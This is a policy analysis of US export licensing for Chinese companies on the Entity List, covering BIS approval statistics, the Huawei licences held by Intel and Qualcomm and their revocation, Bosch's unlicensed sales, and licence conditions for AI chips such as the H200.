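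Changes to a buyer's details can also make a licence harder to find. A buyer can move within the same country without anyone telling BIS, so a search by address may miss the licence. If the buyer changes its name but not its owners or legal status, BIS can approve the change in a letter to the exporter, which must keep the letter with its records. Officials searching for the new name could miss the licence if nobody had linked the letter to the licence. Chinese companies may also appear under several English spellings.

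Even a correct match may not show where the goods are, because approved end users can normally pass goods to each other. The listed company may have received more or fewer servers than originally planned.

BIS could shift some of the work of finding affected licences to exporters by announcing that it was suspending every licence for a sale in which a newly listed company takes part. Exporters know which forwarders they use and are more likely than BIS to have heard that a customer has changed its name. BIS could also require them to report how much they had yet to ship. Some exporters would miss a match or interpret the order differently, but BIS would not have to find every licence before it could stop the shipments.

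Congress might not learn how many licences were affected. ECRA requires an annual report that summarises approved licence applications for "proscribed persons", but a licence BIS approved before the buyer was listed may not fall into that category.

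## How many licences were granted for listed Chinese companies

Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 licence applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, with a total licensed value of about $335 billion. Exporters probably shipped only a small part of that amount. The licences went almost entirely to suppliers of companies already on the list, so the total can't be used to tell how many licences were still in use when a company was added.

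### The totals for 2018 to 2023

BIS published the figures in July 2024, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked for them. They cover 3,934 applications.

| Outcome | Applications | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | about $335 billion | $127 million |
| Denied, revoked or returned without action | 1,293 | $545 billion | $421 million |

BIS therefore approved 67 per cent of applications by number but only 38 per cent by value. It did not say how many of the other 1,293 were revocations, so the public cannot tell how many licences for listed Chinese companies it revoked in those six years. The only separate figure for revocations is from early 2024, when BIS revoked eight more licences involving Huawei.

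Licence applications for listed Chinese companies rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, when they made up about 28 per cent of all licence applications for China. BIS attributed the rise to the growth of the list and above all to the addition of Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, because both were large buyers. By 2023 the share had fallen to 16 per cent.

BIS approved $222 billion in 2021 alone, two-thirds of the six-year total of $335 billion. It approved over $23 billion more in the first three months of 2022 (Freifeld, 2023, *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*). These two periods make up nearly three-quarters of the total. The share approved before the chip rules of October 2022 must be higher, because BIS also approved licences in 2019, 2020 and the middle of 2022. If they had the usual four-year term, the licences for most of the $335 billion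 have expired by now unless BIS extended them.

### Why the approval rate is lower by value

On average, the applications that failed were worth more than three times as much as those that succeeded. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noticed a similar pattern in BIS's figures for all exports to China in the 2021 fiscal year. BIS denied applications worth more in total than those it approved, and CSET suggested that it may have approved many smaller licences and denied fewer, larger ones.

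A few enormous applications can distort the totals. BIS's *U.S. Trade with Taiwan 2021* shows an extreme case. BIS approved 90 per cent of that year's applications for Taiwan but only 1 per cent of their total value, because it returned 145 applications worth $708 billion. Those applications averaged nearly $5 billion each, and together they were worth 19 times what the United States exported to Taiwan that year, more than anyone could have expected to sell.

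Officials may have refused the biggest sales to listed Chinese companies because those sales were the most dangerous, but BIS has not published enough data to test this. Its $545 billion figure combines denied and returned applications, and a return isn't always a refusal. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023), an application may be returned because the exporter withdrew it or left out a document, or because the sale qualified for a licence exception. Some exporters also correct a returned application and file it again, so the totals may count the same sale twice.

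Any approval rate depends heavily on whether returned applications are included. For all exports to China from 2018 to 2022, CSET calculated an average rate above 90 per cent without them and 73 per cent with them. Critics can cite the higher figure to make BIS look lenient, and BIS can cite the lower one to defend itself.

Neither rate is a good measure of how strict BIS is. An application costs money and took an average of 79 days in fiscal year 2022, so few companies apply when they expect BIS to deny the licence. If BIS announced a much tougher policy for a listed company, suppliers with weak cases would stop applying, and the approval rate might go up.

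### The Huawei and SMIC figures from 2020 and 2021

In November 2020, Congress requested licensing data on every Chinese company on the Entity List. The first documents arrived in May 2021 and covered only Huawei and SMIC, according to a later letter from McCaul (2023). The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release them that October. In early 2023, it published a second set, which covered all listed Chinese companies but only for the first quarter of 2022.

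| Decisions | Listed companies | Approved | Approval rate by number | Approved value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 | Huawei | 113 | 69% | $61.4 billion |
| 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 | SMIC | 188 | 91% | $41.9 billion |
| January to March 2022 | All in China | 192 | 79% | over $23 billion |
| 2018 to 2023 | All in China | 2,641 | 67% | about $335 billion |

In the detailed tables of Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC* (2021), a law firm's summary of the first release, BIS gave the number of Huawei applications as 169, but the approvals, denials and returns add up to 163. The 69 per cent approval rate is based on 163 applications, and would be 67 per cent with 169.

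BIS denied one SMIC application worth $57,408,000 and two Huawei applications worth $57,408,002 together. Most likely, one application named both companies, and an exporter valued the other Huawei application at $2. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported a combined total of 301 licences worth almost $103 billion. That total is too high if BIS also counted some approved applications under both companies.

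Some of the SMIC licences may also predate its listing. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, after the period had begun, and the published totals do not separate approvals from before and after that date. Probably few were issued before the listing, since most of the 188 covered goods that would not normally have needed a licence until SMIC was listed.

BIS objected to the release, calling it "an arbitrary snapshot in time" that risked politicising licensing. A former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration agreed that the period was too short to be an accurate guide, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. BIS also complained that the approval rates left out pending applications that officials intended to deny, as the law firm Barnes, Richardson & Colburn noted in *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021).

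The later figures largely support BIS. By 20 April 2021 it had denied or returned only about $31 billion of Huawei and SMIC applications, but for 2021 as a whole it denied, revoked or returned $337 billion involving listed Chinese companies. Most of the $337 billion must have come later in the year or involved other companies. The overall approval rate was also higher in both of the committee's releases than in the six-year total. Still, BIS had the fuller data all along and could have corrected the impression left by the releases long before July 2024.

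### What the licences were for

Most of the Huawei and SMIC licences covered goods that the US government does not consider especially sensitive. Of Huawei's 113 licences, 80 were for "EAR99" items, which fall under the EAR but are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. Another 25 were for items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Neither type of item typically needs a licence for China. Together, they made up 93 per cent of Huawei's approvals and 79 per cent of SMIC's. Of SMIC's remaining 39 licences, 26 were for equipment and other items used to process materials.

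However, "not sensitive" is a legal category, and BIS acknowledged that nearly half of the items in these two groups were semiconductors. A chip ordinary enough to be sold to most Chinese buyers without a licence can still be valuable to a company that the government is trying to hold back. BIS added that in many cases Huawei or SMIC was not the end user.

The 2022 figures led to a similar dispute. The committee's chart showed that 115 of the 192 approved licences contained controlled technology. BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) described the licences as primarily for "low-technology" EAR99 and other items that raised no significant security concern. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a single application can list several kinds of goods. In the committee's data, nine of the 15 denied applications for controlled technology also included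 EAR99 items. A licence for one controlled component and a thousand EAR99 items would count as controlled in the committee's chart and still fit BIS's description.

In *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*, McCaul, by then the committee's chairman, called the approvals "absolutely astounding" and said BIS had denied only 8 per cent of the applications. That figure is correct but leaves out the 31 applications that BIS returned, another 13 per cent. BIS replied that officials from four departments had reviewed every application, and that the totals did not show any restrictive conditions attached to the approvals. Nobody outside the government can check how much the conditions mattered, because BIS keeps them confidential.

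### How much trade the values represent

Licence values are estimates of future sales, and Commerce told Reuters in 2021 that exporters used only about half of all licences. Even that figure may overstate the trade, because a licence counts as used after a single shipment.

The Taiwan figures allow a rough comparison of licensed and actual exports. In 2021, BIS approved licences worth $8.8 billion for Taiwan, and American exporters shipped goods worth $474 million there under BIS licences. Spread evenly over four years, the $8.8 billion would come to $2.2 billion a year, more than four times the amount shipped. The comparison isn't exact, because some shipments used licences from earlier years and American export statistics exclude foreign-made goods sent from other countries. Taiwan is also a different market from China. But the result is consistent with the firearms licences, which were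 mostly unused by value when BIS revoked them.

For China, the Congressional Research Service (2022), which advises Congress, reported that BIS reviewed licence applications worth $112 billion in 2020. In the same year, American companies exported about $478 million of goods on the Commerce Control List to China under licence. The export figure excludes foreign-made goods and licensed EAR99 goods, which made up much of what Huawei's suppliers sold, so the actual gap between applications and licensed exports is smaller, though probably still large.

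Foreign-made goods also inflate the totals after August 2020, when the foreign direct product rule for Huawei took effect. The difference between the 2019 and 2021 totals therefore partly reflects the wider reach of US law.

The totals also include sales in which the listed company was only an intermediary. If an American firm uses a listed distributor to send $50 million of scanners to an unlisted Chinese hospital, the whole $50 million counts. BIS left out applications if the exporter had removed the listed company before the final version, which avoids only some of this inflation.

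The number of licences is a better guide than the dollar total to how often BIS approved applications, but a licence for touchscreen sensors and one for chip-making tools count equally in that number. To judge how much the approvals helped listed companies, Congress would need figures on actual shipments by type of product, which the published data do not include.

### Far fewer approvals in 2025

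BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year gives more recent totals. It lists over 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei, and only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. BIS granted the 16 for unusual situations, such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. The figures seem to cover listed companies in all countries, so they are not directly comparable with the 2,641 for China.

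BIS granted an average of about 44 licences a month under Biden and fewer than two in the later period. It presented the drop as the end of "rubber-stamping". That is unfair to the Biden administration in one respect, because many of the approvals followed policies inherited from the first Trump administration, which approved $87 billion of licences for Huawei after listing it, according to Reuters.

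The fall is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that BIS has become much stricter. BIS did not report how many applications it received for listed companies in 2025 or how many it denied. Exporters may have stopped applying, or their applications may still be pending. According to a July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the agency had slowed its licensing "to a trickle" and the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff.

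However, BIS reports that it processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025 in an average of 62 days, up from 60 the year before. That average covers only finished applications, so it can stay low while difficult ones pile up, and applications for listed companies are among the most difficult. A stricter policy and a backlog probably both contributed.

### Licences in use on the day of listing

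All of these totals cover BIS's decisions in a given period. Working out how many licences remain in place on the day a company is listed would require the number still in force that day, their expiry dates and their unshipped balances. The totals for 2018 to 2023 appear to include only companies that were on the list when BIS decided the application. If BIS had searched its older records for every company that later joined the list, it would almost certainly have found more than five applications in 2018, when Huawei and SMIC were not yet listed.

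McCaul asked for much of the missing information about Huawei in March 2023, when BIS was reportedly considering an end to new licences for the company. In a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), he asked whether BIS would revoke the current licences and, if not, how many would remain in effect, for how long and at what value. The July 2024 summary does not answer these questions. The committee may know more than the public, because a spokesperson for its Republican leadership said that BIS had supplied further, unreleased data, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

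For most companies that BIS listed before October 2022, there were probably few existing licences. The Congressional Research Service found that in 2020 about 98 per cent, by value, of American exports to China of goods on the Commerce Control List went without a licence. The Huawei and SMIC data also suggest this, since about 84 per cent of those approvals covered goods that typically needed no licence for other Chinese buyers.

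That reasoning is weaker for companies that buy advanced chips or the tools to make them, because the country-wide controls make it more likely that licences are already in use when such a company is listed.

BIS should be able to count such licences, but the work is slow. It told Congress that its licensing system dated largely from 2006 and that staff had to extract and check much of the data by hand, which increased the risk of errors. A one-off count for a single company would be much easier than the six-year summary, and officials deciding whether to list a company would have good reason to ask for it.

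### The reporting law of 2025

Congress has since tried to make the reporting routine. In August 2025 President Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, which requires the Commerce Secretary to report every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. According to the law firm Steptoe, its original sponsors were Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

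For each application in the previous year, the report must list the exporter, the end user and its location, the item and its estimated value, the submission date and BIS's decision. It must also include the date, place and result of any checks on how the recipients used the goods. BIS completed 1,786 post-delivery checks in the 2025 fiscal year, but its annual report does not show how many involved listed companies.

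The law covers companies in Country Group D:5, which includes China, if they appear on the Entity List or on BIS's separate list of military end users. It does not cover listed companies elsewhere. BIS would not have to report applications to supply Megaspeed, for example, because it is based in Singapore. The law also does not cover Chinese companies that appear only on the Pentagon's list.

Only the aggregate statistics may become public. The details of individual applications are exempt from disclosure, and BIS must leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer at Foley Hoag, told Export Compliance Daily that companies should also consider the risk of leaks and of questions from Congress before applying. He expected BIS to take longer over applications that would appear in the report. If he is right, the law may reduce the number of licences granted.

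The first report was due by 19 August 2026. BIS does not appear to have announced delivering it, and neither committee seems to have published any statistics from it, though the committees may have received it privately. The duty to report also depends on "the availability of appropriations", which BIS could use to excuse a delay. BIS's annual report for the 2025 fiscal year, a separate document that ECRA already required, summarises the approvals for listed companies in three sentences.

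The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee relied on his powers under ECRA when he released records of AI chip licences in November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) does not mention the new annual report. ECRA already lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee demand licensing information. Morrison Foerster concluded that the 2025 law does not fundamentally change this authority, though it could give Congress the information sooner and more regularly.

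Even a complete report would only partly cover licences issued before listing. If BIS approved a licence in March and listed the buyer in October, the next report might include the application, because the buyer would be on the list by the time officials compiled it. But an application that BIS decided two years before the listing would probably not appear, even though the licence could still have half of its four-year term left. The law also does not require the report to include expiry dates, unshipped balances or later revocations. To learn what remained of an older licence, a committee would have to ask separately, as McCaul did for Huawei.

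## The Huawei licences, from approval to revocation

The Huawei licences that McCaul asked about in 2023 are the best-documented case of BIS approving sales to a listed company and later revoking its approval. After listing Huawei in 2019, BIS let American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm supply it. BIS reportedly revoked several licences in January 2021 and had reportedly stopped approving most new ones by January 2023. It revoked eight more in early 2024. The 2024 revocations cost the suppliers little and came too late to do much damage to Huawei's phone business, though Huawei still relied on Intel for its laptops.

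### Why Huawei's review policy was looser

Huawei's entry has carried a presumption of denial since May 2019, but the government began to soften it within two months. Following a directive from President Trump, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in July 2019 that his department would license sales that posed no threat to national security. Ross added that the presumption still applied, according to International Trade Insights. Fortune (2023) reported that suppliers had complained they stood to lose billions of dollars in annual sales.

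BIS wrote part of this softer policy into its regulations in August 2020, in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The rule provided case-by-case review for foreign-made items that could support telecoms equipment only below the 5G level, such as 4G. Everything else kept the presumption of denial. Under the rule's wording, a 4G chip made in Asia could get a more lenient review than the same chip shipped from the United States. But BIS also stated in the rule that it intended to treat American and foreign-made goods comparably. Its July 2024 summary of China licensing describes Huawei's policy as case-by-case without limiting this to foreign-made goods.

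A supplier to Huawei therefore had a reasonable chance of getting a licence if its product was no use for 5G. The policy let a much broader range of goods reach Huawei than is typical for a listed company, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024).

BIS refused to relax the policy further. An industry association asked it to exempt chips based on technology that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier, but BIS replied that the government needed to review every transaction. Another commenter asked BIS to promise licences for less sensitive American goods that Huawei could easily buy elsewhere, which BIS did not do.

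### What Intel and Qualcomm could sell

American chipmakers had to stop supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, when new restrictions took effect. About a week later, Intel confirmed that it had licences to continue supplying certain products, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) later reported in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* that the licences covered central processors for Huawei's laptops.

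Qualcomm got its licence in November 2020 for several mobile device products, including some 4G chips, and had other applications pending. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon expected a "limited impact" because consumers were moving to 5G phones, according to another Reuters report in TechCentral.

The licence was probably worth more to Huawei than to Qualcomm. Huawei had been a fairly small customer, using Qualcomm's chips in its cheaper phones and its own designs in its flagships. But US restrictions had just cut off its access to chip design software and manufacturing tools, and analysts thought its stockpile could run out early in 2021. Qualcomm's 4G chips let Huawei keep selling phones while it looked for a replacement.

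### The revocations of January 2021

In the last days of Trump's first term, Commerce told several suppliers it was revoking some of their Huawei licences and intended to refuse dozens of applications. Reuters' *Trump admin slams China's Huawei, halting shipments from Intel, others* cited an email from the Semiconductor Industry Association that mentioned at least one revocation. One unnamed source put the total at eight licences held by four companies, and two sources said the Japanese memory chipmaker Kioxia was one of those companies. The revocations are well supported, but the figure of eight is less certain because Commerce would not discuss specific decisions. These revocations are separate from the eight that BIS reported in 2024.

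The departments had failed to agree on about 150 applications, worth $120 billion. From 4 January, senior officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy met about half a dozen times and wrote detailed guidance on which technologies could support 5G. They applied it to the disputed applications and decided to refuse most. Reuters' source said the officials revoked the eight existing licences to make them consistent with the refusals. BIS gave a similar reason for revoking firearms licences in 2024.

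Politics affected the timing. Corey Stewart, whom Commerce had hired for two months at the end of the administration, had pressed for tougher China policies. But the officials applied a common technical standard, which is easier to defend than choosing companies one by one.

The refusals took longer to have an effect than the announcement suggested. BIS's published data show only two denials of Huawei applications between November 2020 and 20 April 2021, along with 48 applications returned without action. Three months later, most of the roughly 150 disputed applications had therefore not been formally denied, although an intended refusal normally becomes final after 45 days. The Biden administration may have kept some of these cases open. It left Intel's permission to sell laptop processors in place, despite Reuters' headline about halted shipments.

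### The unannounced halt of 2023

By January 2023 the Biden administration had stopped approving licences for most exports to Huawei, according to three people cited in *U.S. stops granting export licenses for China's Huawei* (Freifeld, Alper and Nellis, 2023). One described a new policy of denial for items below the 5G level, including 4G, Wi-Fi 6 and 7, artificial intelligence, high-performance computing and cloud products. Another said officials were already refusing 4G chips they might have approved earlier.

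Huawei's business had changed since 2019. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA official then at the think tank CNAS, told Hille and Sevastopulo (2023, *Washington Halts Licenses for U.S. Companies to Export to Huawei*) that the halt in licences was partly due to Huawei's expansion into cloud computing and undersea cables. A 4G cut-off for licences made more sense when the main worry was Huawei's lead in 5G networks, but it was a poor test for a company that also sold cloud services.

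The Financial Times, Bloomberg and Reuters reported on the change, but Commerce never confirmed a halt. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 28 February that the policy was "under assessment". The following week, in a letter the committee published as *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* (2023), McCaul asked whether a halt had begun and noted that nothing had appeared in the Federal Register. The written policy seems to have stayed the same. In a June 2026 enforcement order, BIS still describes case-by-case review as the applicable policy for foreign-made goods below the 5G level.

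Officials appear to have become much stricter without changing the rule. BIS can do this because case-by-case review leaves it free to refuse almost anything. But the stricter approach applied only to new applications, so Intel and Qualcomm could keep shipping under their existing licences.

### May 2024: a laptop, a letter and a revocation

In April 2024 Huawei released the MateBook X Pro, its first AI-enabled laptop, which ran on Intel's Core Ultra 9 processor. In a letter on 24 April, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Elise Stefanik, both Republicans, urged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to "immediately revoke all export licenses to Huawei" (Office of Senator Rubio, 2024). They argued that the processor could perform AI tasks without relying on cloud servers, which would make it easier for China to evade US technology restrictions.

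On 7 May, 13 days after the letter, Commerce told Intel and Qualcomm that it was revoking licences, effective immediately. Both companies told investors within days. Qualcomm's filing, which Clarke (2024) quotes in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*, was more specific than Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024).

| | Intel | Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|
| Goods affected | "Consumer-related items" | 4G chips and certain others, including Wi-Fi |
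| Customer | "A customer in China" | Huawei Device and its affiliates |
| Revenue forecast for the quarter | Still $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, but below the midpoint | Unchanged |
| Longer-term outlook | Growth in 2024, as before | No Huawei chip revenue expected after 2024 anyway |

Raimondo said the decision was not a change in policy but might reflect "an increased focus on AI". She told Reuters that if Commerce had licensed a chip that "now we discover had AI capabilities, we're going to revoke the license" (quoted in Fox Business, *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections*, 2024).

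Section 750.8 allows this, but Raimondo's standard is very broad. Chipmakers now build AI functions into ordinary laptop and phone processors, and Raimondo did not say how powerful a chip had to be to lose its licence. The word "discover" is also odd, because the laptop was marketed on its AI features. The AI explanation fits Intel's processors much better than Qualcomm's 4G and Wi-Fi chips.

The stricter approach reported in 2023 explains both decisions better. It covered 4G, recent Wi-Fi and AI products, and the licences Intel and Qualcomm lost in 2024 were for much the same products. Commerce appears to have extended to some older licences a policy it had been applying to new applications for more than a year. The laptop and the lawmakers' letter probably influenced when it acted.

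The revocations may have come only a few months before the licences would have expired. If the revoked licences were the ones granted in late 2020, and had the usual four-year term, Intel's would have expired by about September 2024 and Qualcomm's by November. Qualcomm's forecast of no Huawei chip revenue after 2024 fits this timetable, although Huawei's use of its own chips may also explain the forecast.

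### How far eight revocations went

In July 2024 BIS disclosed that it had revoked eight Huawei licences since the start of the year, but it did not name the holders. The total evidently includes the licences that Intel and Qualcomm lost in May.

McCaul, whom officials had briefed, described the decision as "blocking any chips sold to Huawei" in an interview for Hawkins and Wasson (2024), *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked*. The licensing data suggest that he overstated its scope. BIS approved 113 Huawei licences, worth $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021 alone. With four-year terms, these would still have been in force in May 2024 unless BIS had already revoked them. Eight revocations would have left most of them in place, probably including some for chips, since many of the approved items were semiconductors.

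BIS therefore did much less than Rubio and Stefanik had asked. This was defensible if the remaining licences were for office furniture and touchscreen sensors, but the public cannot check because it has no list of them.

### What the suppliers lost

Qualcomm earned about $560 million from Huawei products in the little over seven months of its 2024 fiscal year before it lost the licence, according to its annual report as summarised by Sun (2024). That is about 2 per cent of the $28.7 billion in revenue that Qualcomm (2024) reported for the first nine months of that fiscal year. At the same pace, Qualcomm would have sold Huawei roughly another $600 million of chips by the end of December 2024. This is probably an upper limit, because Qualcomm expected the business to shrink to nothing.

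Qualcomm's revenue still rose 11 per cent in the quarter when Commerce revoked the licence, helped by higher sales to other phone makers and to carmakers. But when Qualcomm reported those results, it warned of lost revenue from the revocation, and its shares gave up their gains in extended trading, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

Qualcomm still earned income from Huawei after the revocation through an agreement, separate from its chip sales, to license 5G patents to Huawei. The agreement was due to expire early in Qualcomm's 2025 fiscal year, and the two companies were negotiating a renewal.

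Intel did not say how much revenue it would lose. If it had previously expected revenue at the midpoint of its forecast range, the shortfall for the quarter could not have exceeded $500 million, because a larger one would have forced it to lower the range. The true figure was probably much smaller. Rasgon estimated that Huawei shipped about five million computers a year, or 2 per cent of the world market, so Intel would barely notice the loss even if it had supplied every processor.

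### What Huawei lost

Huawei had found a substitute for Qualcomm's phone chips before the revocation. Light Reading's *US shuts Qualcomm door after Huawei has bolted* reported that Huawei's consumer sales fell by 50 per cent in 2021 and another 12 per cent in 2022, even though Qualcomm was supplying it with 4G chips. Consumer sales grew 17 per cent in 2023, mainly because of the Mate 60 Pro, which used a 5G-capable Kirin chip designed by Huawei and made by SMIC. Huawei's smartphone sales in the first six weeks of 2024 were 64 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

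These figures suggest that access to 5G chips mattered far more to Huawei's phone business than Qualcomm's licence did. Huawei's phone sales collapsed while the licence was in force and recovered before Commerce revoked it. Qualcomm's chief financial officer reportedly confirmed that Huawei would not buy 4G chips from the company in future, and TrendForce described the effect on Huawei's phone processors as limited.

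The revocation was more likely to hurt Huawei's laptop business, though this was a small part of the company. Huawei's laptops still relied on Intel processors when Commerce acted, and it would have needed another supplier once its stocks ran out. The main alternative for Windows laptops was AMD, which is also American and would also have needed a licence.

Huawei has had little chance of getting replacement licences since then. BIS reported only 16 new licences for all listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025. Huawei's access to American goods in 2025 and 2026 has therefore depended much less on old licences and more on whether BIS would approve new ones.

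### Should BIS have issued the licences?

Republican lawmakers argued that BIS should never have let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. Rubio and Stefanik wrote that the 2020 licences had helped keep Huawei's computer and smartphone businesses "alive". This is plausible, because Qualcomm's chips let Huawei keep selling phones, and keep some of its customers, while it could not make its own advanced chips. Intel's processors did the same for its laptops for even longer.

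But the lawmakers also blamed the licences for Huawei's comeback, and the evidence for that is weaker. The phone that led the recovery ran on a chip from SMIC. Rubio and Stefanik noted that SMIC had allegedly used equipment from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. If so, controls on chip-making tools affected Huawei's recovery more than the licences for 4G chips did. Refusing those licences in 2020 would have made the years before the recovery harder for Huawei, but might also have led it to develop its own chips sooner.

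BIS's main defence was that licensing lets officials see sales to Huawei that they would otherwise miss, since the Entity List covers goods that most Chinese companies can buy without a licence. This is a good argument for requiring a licence but a weaker one for granting it, because officials see the application whether or not they approve it. Officials learn more by approving a sale only if BIS attaches conditions, such as a duty to report deliveries, and BIS does not publish the conditions on Huawei's licences.

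BIS also argued that refusing to license goods that are widely available elsewhere does little for national security and hurts American companies. It pointed out that Congress has required the government to consider foreign availability since 1969. The argument is convincing for touchscreen sensors, which Huawei could buy from Chinese manufacturers, but much less so for laptop processors, because Huawei still depended on Intel in 2024. The foreign direct product rule also weakens the argument when applied to other advanced chips, since many foreign suppliers use American technology and need a licence too.

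Suppliers worried that customers would see them as unreliable. A company that builds a product around an American chip has to consider that the supply could end the day Commerce sends a letter, as it did for Huawei. US controls had already pushed Huawei towards its own chips, which is some evidence for this concern, but that shift began well before May 2024, so the revocation can't have caused it. The more lasting damage may be the loss of other Chinese customers, who could decide to avoid American suppliers before BIS lists those customers too.

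Licensing one company at a time can also be unfair to its competitors. AMD had also applied for a licence, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Imposes Further Sanctions, Revoking Intel and Qualcomm's License to Supply Chips* (2024). If BIS lets one company sell laptop processors to Huawei but not its rival, it protects the first from competition. Revoking Intel's licence removed any such advantage, but BIS could have prevented it in 2020 by approving both companies or refusing both.

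The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and suppressing Chinese companies without justification. The US government has published reasons for listing Huawei, including criminal charges that the company evaded sanctions on Iran and conspired to steal trade secrets. Huawei has pleaded not guilty. But the US government has not published evidence that consumer laptops or 4G phones with American chips helped the Chinese military. Beijing's complaint is therefore stronger against these revocations than against the listing, but it is about policy and gives Huawei no legal claim.

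### Bosch's unlicensed sales

BIS can see sales to Huawei only when suppliers apply for licences. The German engineering group Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and automotive software without a licence between September 2020 and September 2024, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). Two of its German subsidiaries committed 109 violations, the last more than four months after Commerce revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences. Revoking licences could not have stopped these sales because Bosch did not have one.

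The products were in the low-sensitivity EAR99 category. The sensors detect things such as motion and pressure in phones, wearable devices and cars. Some of them were made in Germany with machines based on American technology, so the foreign direct product rule for Huawei applied. On 25 August 2020, just over a week after the rule took effect, a compliance employee in Germany advised that products with less than 25 per cent American content would generally be unaffected. This advice confused the rule with a separate test, which depends on how much of a product's content is American, not on the equipment used to make it.

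Bosch then missed several chances to correct the mistake. In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested its chips warned it that the rule probably applied. In February 2021, a supplier of production machines asked Bosch to certify that the machines would not be used for Huawei's products, and staff signed after an executive sent them the incorrect advice. Another potential manufacturer raised the problem in June 2023 and mentioned a $300 million penalty that BIS had imposed on the data-storage company Seagate for unauthorised sales to Huawei.

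BIS might have licensed some of these sales if Bosch had asked, since it approved many other EAR99 items for Huawei. Bosch eventually reported the violations itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of this as credit for profits Bosch gave up in a related settlement with the Justice Department. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials had agreed four months earlier to pay $252 million for unlicensed shipments of chip-making equipment to another listed Chinese company, which was twice the value of the equipment and the legal maximum.

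## Why existing licences matter for AI chips

BIS revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei in 2024, when the licences probably had only months left to run. A similar delay in revoking licences for AI chips would matter more. Revocation can stop only chips that have not yet shipped, and a chip already running in a Chinese data centre can keep working for years without its maker's help. Any model trained on it will still exist after the licence is revoked.

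Suppose BIS licenses 150,000 chips for a Chinese cloud company, and the supplier ships 12,500 a month for a year. Revoking the licence after three months would stop 112,500 chips from shipping, while revoking it after nine would stop only 37,500. The six-month delay gives the buyer 75,000 more chips, or 375,000 chip-years of computing if each chip works for five years. Officials may therefore achieve more by suspending a licence early, on incomplete evidence, than by revoking it a year later on strong evidence. The supplier bears the cost if the suspicion is wrong.

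### Licences for the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to avoid the October 2023 controls, so BIS had no H20 licences to revoke before April 2025. That month the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence anyway, and in August President Trump offered licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The H200 is a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of it and of AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to an analysis on JD Supra. BIS's rule of January 2026 put the policy into effect, but it does not include the fee. The government instead collects it through an import tariff, whose legality is disputed. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

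A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By the manufacturers' specifications, the MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 is further below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China.

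The exporter must also certify several things to BIS, including that:

- exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or use foundry capacity needed for them
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have
- no party to the sale is on the Entity List or is a military end user, and no such party will get remote access to the chips
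- the buyer screens its remote users, and the exporter has given BIS a list of any from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips

The volume limit is looser than it may sound because it has no fixed ceiling and is based on everything American customers have received from the product's launch to the date of the application. If they had received a million H200s, for example, China could receive 500,000. The Chinese allowance for a successful product therefore grows each month, even when American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

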